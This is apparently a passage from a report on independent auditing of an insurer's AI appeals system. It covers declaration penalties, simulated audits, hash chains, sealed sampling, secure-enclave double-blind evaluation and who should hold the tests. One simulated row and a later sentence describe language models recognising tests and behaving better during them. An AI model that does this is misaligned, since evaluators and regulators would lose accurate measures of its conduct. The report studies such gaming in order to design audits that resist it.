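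Suppose half of the insurer's appeals concern dental work, where its system errs 2% of the time, and half concern cancer treatment, where it errs 10% of the time. The true error rate is 6%, and a test using that mix of cases would pass the system about once in 500 attempts. If the insurer declares that 90% of its appeals are dental, the error rate in the auditor's sample falls to 2.8% and the chance of passing rises to about 55%.

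deVadoss's remedy is a penalty that grows as the declared mix departs from real traffic. The deployer then chooses the declaration q that maximises

V × P(q) − λ × S(q)

where V is the value of passing, P(q) is the chance of passing, λ sets the size of the penalty, and S(q) is the average quadratic score of the declaration. To score one real case, the regulator counts the kind of case that arrived as 1 and every other kind as 0, subtracts the declared shares, and adds up the squares of the differences. A truthful declaration has the lowest average. For the insurer, the truth (50% dental) averages 0.5 and the exaggeration (90% dental) averages 0.82. The exaggeration therefore costs an extra 0.32λ, and it stops paying once λ is more than about 1.7 times V.

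No finite penalty makes every deployer completely honest. The gain from a tiny exaggeration is proportional to its size, while the penalty is proportional to its square, so a small enough exaggeration usually benefits the deployer. But the penalty ensures that a deployer can hide at most ½ × (highest rate − lowest rate) × √(C × V/λ) of its error rate, where C is the number of kinds of case. With λ at ten times V, the insurer could hide at most about 1.8 percentage points, and a penalty four times as large would halve that limit.

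deVadoss ran five simulated studies to see how large such effects could be.

| Problem | Simulated set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Misdescribed mix | 500 invented deployments, each with eight kinds of case | Systems over the limit passed 46% of the time with no penalty and 0.2% with λ at ten times V |
| Recognised tests | A system with a 6% error rate avoids 60% of its errors whenever it recognises a test | It passed 74% of the time if it recognised every test, 8.7% if it recognised half, and 0.2% if the auditor sampled real traffic in secret |
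| Repeated attempts | 24 tests in a row, with some versions acceptable and others exactly at the limit | The usual test passed at least one bad version in 23% of sequences; halving the allowed risk each time cut this to 1%, but only 21% of good versions then passed |
| Small groups | The system errs 15% of the time for 1% of customers and 2% for everyone else | A 400-case test passed the system 85% of the time; checking the small group properly would take a random sample of 31,200 cases |
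| Counting only errors | The error rate jumps from 2% to 20%, and people take over once a monitor notices | Errors fell from 220 to 41, but total costs rose if human handling of a case cost more than about a fifth as much as an error |

The simulations involved no real model or deployment, and deVadoss designed them after drafting the theory, so they illustrate the theory rather than test it. The result for repeated attempts is still a useful warning, because even an honest insurer that retests each new version at the same standard will eventually approve a bad one. deVadoss also tried a budget that shrinks after each failed test and grows after each pass. It approved 92% of good versions and kept bad versions to a small share of all approvals, but over 24 tests it often let at least one bad version through.

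Language models often detect signs that they are being tested and may then behave better, which is another reason to mix realistic test appeals into the day's work.

deVadoss leaves two attacks unanswered. A deployer that decides which outputs count as failures can corrupt even a perfectly random sample, so someone independent has to judge the sampled cases. The system can also change the cases it receives. If cancer patients hear that the insurer rejects most appeals and stop appealing, the real mix shifts towards dental work, and the penalty can't distinguish this from an innocent change.

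deVadoss suggests that cloud platforms, app stores, payment companies and liability insurers could check the claims, because they can refuse service and see much of the real traffic. But the insurer's cloud platform may also be its model provider, and deVadoss doesn't settle who would supervise such companies.

### Making records hard to alter

Several inexpensive techniques limit how far a self-interested deployer can tamper with its own records. They rely on hashes, short codes that software computes from a file. With a good hash function, changing one comma produces a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code.

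Before it tests a new version, the insurer puts the 400 appeals, the agreed outcomes, the marking rules and the pass mark into one file. It publishes the file's hash or sends it to the regulator. After the test, an auditor hashes the file the insurer hands over. If the two hashes match, the insurer didn't remove the hard appeals after seeing the results.

A short file needs extra protection. If it contained only the word "pay" or "refuse", an outsider could hash both words and see which one matched. The insurer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

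The insurer can do better still by hashing each appeal separately, with its own random number, and then hashing the list of 400 codes. It can later show an auditor one appeal and prove that it belonged to the suite without revealing the other 399. If a customer has an appeal deleted, the insurer can erase the text and the random number but keep the code, so an auditor can still verify the rest.

Chaining the records protects a series of runs. Each record's hash also covers the hash of the record before it, so changing an old record changes every later hash. In a toy version, the chain starts from zero, and each new hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 31, adding the number of passes, and dividing by 997.

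| Record | Passes | Original code | Code if someone changes run 2 to 366 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 368 | 368 | 368 |
| Run 2 | 356 | 797 | 807 |
| Run 3 | 371 | 153 | 463 |

Deleting run 2 would also be detectable, because run 3 would then have the code 812. A real chain covers the whole record, not just the score, and uses a function that people can't reverse. With the toy version, anyone could work out a different set of scores that also gives a final code of 153.

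The insurer could still change run 2 and recalculate every later code, since it has all the files. The change would be detectable if someone else already held the code 153. The insurer should therefore send its latest code every evening to an auditor, a regulator or a timestamping company, which signs it with the date and time. The insurer then has less than a day to alter a new record unnoticed. The outsider stores one line of text a day and never sees a medical file.

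An outsider has to sample real decisions to find out whether the records match what happened to customers. deVadoss proposes a sealed audit. Before the month begins, the auditor picks 200 case numbers at random, publishes a hash of the list and keeps the list secret, so nobody at the insurer knows which appeals to handle with special care. At the end of the month, the auditor reveals the list, anyone can check it against the hash, and independent reviewers decide those appeals afresh. The hash prevents the auditor from choosing cases after seeing the outcomes. The sample also tests whoever certified the system, since a certifier that promised a 4% error rate will look careless if the sample shows 9%.

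The auditor should also check that the log is complete by comparing it with records the insurer doesn't control. The provider's bill shows roughly how many calls the system made, and customers have their refusal letters. If 2% of refusals are missing from the log, an auditor who collects 200 refusal letters from randomly chosen customers and looks for each one in the log has a 98% chance of finding at least one gap.

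None of these techniques can show that the tests were good, since a set of 400 easy dental appeals would still have a valid hash. A chain also can't reveal runs that the insurer never entered. The insurer could rehearse under a separate account, fix whatever failed and record only the final run. Customers may even benefit from those fixes, unless the insurer has tuned the system only to those 400 appeals. A contract can require the insurer to register each run before it starts, and unexplained charges on the provider's bill may expose a rehearsal, but a determined insurer could hide one. A false score entered on the day of the test will also stay in the chain with a valid timestamp.

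### Secrets on both sides

Any test of a hosted model sends the provider every appeal in readable form, and some of this text could accidentally end up in training data even if the contract forbids it. FrontierMath showed that it is hard for outsiders to check a promise not to train on test items.

Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models it examined, and another that found larger models gained more from leaked items. Such studies mostly concern public benchmarks, so they don't show that providers train on their customers' private tests, but test makers still worry about it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) report in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that when OpenAI's o3 model came out, the organisers of the ARC-AGI benchmark tested it on a "semi-private" set and kept their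 fully hidden set away from OpenAI's servers.

The insurer is in a better position than most benchmark makers because it receives new appeals every day. If it replaces a quarter of the suite each year with recent cases, it can compare the system's results on old and new items. A pass rate of 95% on the old items and 88% on the new ones would be a warning, though the new appeals might be harder. The insurer can keep the correct answers from the provider under test by grading the recommendations on its own machines and renting its LLM judge from a different company.

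The insurer can also plant false details in its tests to detect leaks. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a campaign by the security researcher HD Moore, who planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. As a result, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many AI providers, disconnected three providers. The insurer could invent a clinic with an unusual name, include its name and address in a few test items, and ask later models about it. A model that gave the correct address would have got it from the test.

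Providers also have secrets. Bucknall and colleagues list the model's weights, its design, its training methods and data, how it generates answers, and the details of its safeguards. Evaluators may need to see several of these, and they want to hide their test items and sometimes their methods. Each side has a private set, the information it wants to hide, and a required set, the information it needs from the other side. If one side's required set overlaps with the other's private set, there is a privacy problem, or a mutual privacy problem if this happens in both directions.

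A provider that gives an evaluator special access wants to know that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and keeping the model secure. The simplest way to check is to watch everything the evaluator does, but this exposes the test items, which the provider has little need to read for their own sake. Most outside evaluations are voluntary, so the provider can walk away if it dislikes an evaluator's conditions. For this reason, Bucknall and colleagues think providers' secrets are much better protected than evaluators'.

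They argue for hiding methods as well as test items, citing Volkswagen, which programmed some of its cars to recognise the official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering position, and to control pollution properly only during the test. An AI provider wouldn't need such software, since it usually knows when an evaluation is taking place.

Secrecy can also make a test worse. After the evaluator now called METR tested one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about the evaluator's approach. Bucknall and colleagues fairly reply that providers can offer most of this help by giving evaluators more access and information, though this requires more of the provider.

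The insurer's problem is simpler because it seldom needs the model's internals. It mainly needs to know which model version answered, and a provider can reveal that safely by giving each version a unique but meaningless ID. Preventing the provider from reading the appeals is harder.

### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory with keys that even the computer's owner can't read. Chips from companies such as Intel, AMD and Nvidia have them. Trask and colleagues use enclaves for what they call a double-blind evaluation, in which the provider can't see the test and the evaluator can't see the model.

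1. One side rents a protected machine and starts it with open-source software that both sides can inspect.
2. The chip signs a hash of the software that is running. Each side compares it with the hash it expects and sends nothing unless the two match.
3. The provider uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the test, both encrypted. Either side may hide parts of its code, but the hidden parts can use only approved functions that can't send data out.
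4. Both sides approve the run. The machine carries out the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

Google tried double-blind evaluation in 2026 on a small commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the pilot in August. The evaluation institute AVERI tested the model on private prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it on its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. The non-profit OpenMined supplied the software. An earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2024 used only public material, with testers running an old open model, GPT-2, on five rows of data (OpenMined, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*).

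The protection works only if the cloud company and the chipmaker don't collude and the secret keys inside the chip don't leak. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators relied mainly on the chipmakers, and on software the evaluators could check, to keep their prompts from Google. That is much better than relying on a promise, but an insurer would be safer using a cloud that the model provider doesn't own. The published design sends the evaluator only aggregate scores, so the insurer would have to negotiate for item-level results.

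*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses similar hardware for a different purpose, which is to let a company prove a fact about a model or a dataset to someone who can see neither. The chip signs hashes of the model, the data, the operation and the result. An insurer that ran an open model on such hardware could prove to its regulator that a score of 92% came from the suite it had registered, without sending any medical notes. This would prevent the insurer from simply typing in a false score. For datasets too big for protected memory, the system uses a hash that is the same whatever order the software reads the items in.

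The measured costs are low. Chantasantitam and colleagues report less than 11% extra for common operations, apparently on top of the cost of running in protected mode. Trask and colleagues put the cost of protected mode at less than 5%, citing 2023 work rather than the pilot. If both figures held for the insurer, a $200 run of its 400 appeals would cost at most about $233. Security reviews, legal agreements and engineers' time would cost far more, and the provider would have to agree to load its model into someone else's machine.

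Zero-knowledge proofs, a purely mathematical alternative, let a provider prove, for example, that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model. Chantasantitam and colleagues judge that the proofs don't yet match secure hardware on efficiency, scale, flexibility and security together. In the audit schemes that Bucknall and colleagues examined, the provider sees the whole audit, so the schemes would protect the provider's model but not the insurer's appeals. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no method for proving that a provider hadn't logged an evaluator's questions.

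The insurer may soon get some of this protection from an ordinary service. With private inference, a customer can check a certificate that identifies the software running on a protected machine before sending it an encrypted prompt. OpenAI said in November that it was testing this, according to Miller. But one of the three providers that OpenRouter disconnected was apparently Phala, which runs only on protected hardware. An insurer should have an expert check the certificates and the software behind them before relying on such a service.

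### Comparing the possible holders

Technical protection can make a deployer's records more credible, and someone other than the deployer could also hold the tests. A custodian is a body that holds tests or records for others under agreed rules of access. A sector pool is a test suite that competitors in an industry build and share.

| Holder | Independence | Fit to the deployment | Comparability | Cost | Continuity |
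|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Low, since it tests its own product | Low, unless customers supply the cases | High among its own customers | Low for the deployer | Ends when the provider closes the service |
| Deployer | Independent of the provider but not of its own interests | High | Low | About $16,000 for 400 appeals, plus upkeep | Good with backups and trained staff |
| Independent custodian | High if its income doesn't depend on the results | High for deployers' own suites, lower for common tests | High for common tests | Fees or grants | Depends on long-term funding |
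| Sector pool | Medium, since members may all want lenient tests | Fairly high | High among members | Shared | Survives the loss of one member |
| Public body | High towards companies, less so towards politicians | Low to medium | High | Mostly public money | Depends on budgets and political priorities |

An independent custodian can run a common test with secret items, as MLCommons does with its safety benchmark AILuminate. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the benchmark has 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test in each language. A custodian can also keep a sealed copy of the insurer's own suite and records. The custodian needs no knowledge of insurance to do this, and an auditor could get the copy even if the insurer went bankrupt or lost its files.

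A pool is most useful to small insurers. At $40 an appeal for two reviewers' time, a shared set of 1,000 appeals would cost $40,000, or $2,000 for each of 20 members. A pool also lets insurers test for errors that affect few people. In deVadoss's example, the auditor needs 312 cases from the small group itself. An insurer with 2,000 appeals a year would have only about 20 from a group that makes up 1% of its customers, but 20 such insurers would together have about 400.

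The members may not need to put their files in one place. MedPerf, an MLCommons platform for medical AI, sends the model to each institution and runs the test there, so the patients' data never leave. Insurers could do the same with an open model, or with a commercial one if the provider accepted secure hardware.

The best current example of a public holder is NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched in July. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes two groups of volunteers. Data providers submit a dataset that nobody else can access and a task for AI models to perform on it, and model providers submit models. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment, so the data can't leak into training, and publishes each model's scores with a measure of their uncertainty. Data providers learn how leading models perform on their own task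 without building any testing equipment.

AITE is still very small. It started with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics and video events, and results from a single model. NIST plans to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tasks, but has set no firm dates. In the early phases, NIST will choose datasets partly by how easy they are to add. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page says NIST will protect submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material. The page also warns that a model's results on these few tasks don't predict its results on new ones.

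An insurer could eventually offer AITE a set of anonymised appeals and learn which models handle them best. The results would be more independent than those from the insurer's own tests and easy to compare. But AITE evaluates models, so the insurer would still need private tests of its own document search, instructions and staff. It would also depend on providers to volunteer their models.

### Designing a test without the means to run it

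Whoever holds the tests also needs a way to run them. In the twelve African projects that Adan and colleagues studied using the PAAI framework (power, access, adequacy and independence), control of the design alone brought at most partial independence. The teams for three language benchmarks, Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench, led the design of their own tests but relied on outside credits for computing or model access. IrokoBench's team had to combine five short-term sources. Only two projects reached high independence, and both also controlled their means of testing. Sunbird AI in Uganda paid for its computing with a foundation grant, and South Africa's SAfriSenti project used university hardware and rented cloud machines with no outside funding.

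A Spanish-led study of ultrasound scans from five African countries ran on one consumer graphics card, so expensive equipment wasn't always the obstacle. African hospitals supplied the scans, and local clinicians received credit as co-authors for collecting them, but no African institution designed the study or analysed the results.

Adan and colleagues found a similar division of work in three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes. In each test, the institutes that led it also ran the models. For a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the lead institute ran them and scored the results with its tools. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili but didn't control the judges. National wealth doesn't fully explain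 who ran the models, because there is no record that Canada ran any either.

Canada and Kenya may have chosen their roles, but public documents can't show whether they did. Running the tests is also linked to independence partly by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence.

Even so, an insurer could easily end up like IrokoBench's team. If it owns 400 appeals but can run them only on a vendor's platform with a provider's free credits, either company can stop the testing. To avoid this, the insurer needs a harness it can run itself, a budget for model calls, and an account with a second provider. A pool or custodian needs the same things, plus funding that outlasts one project.
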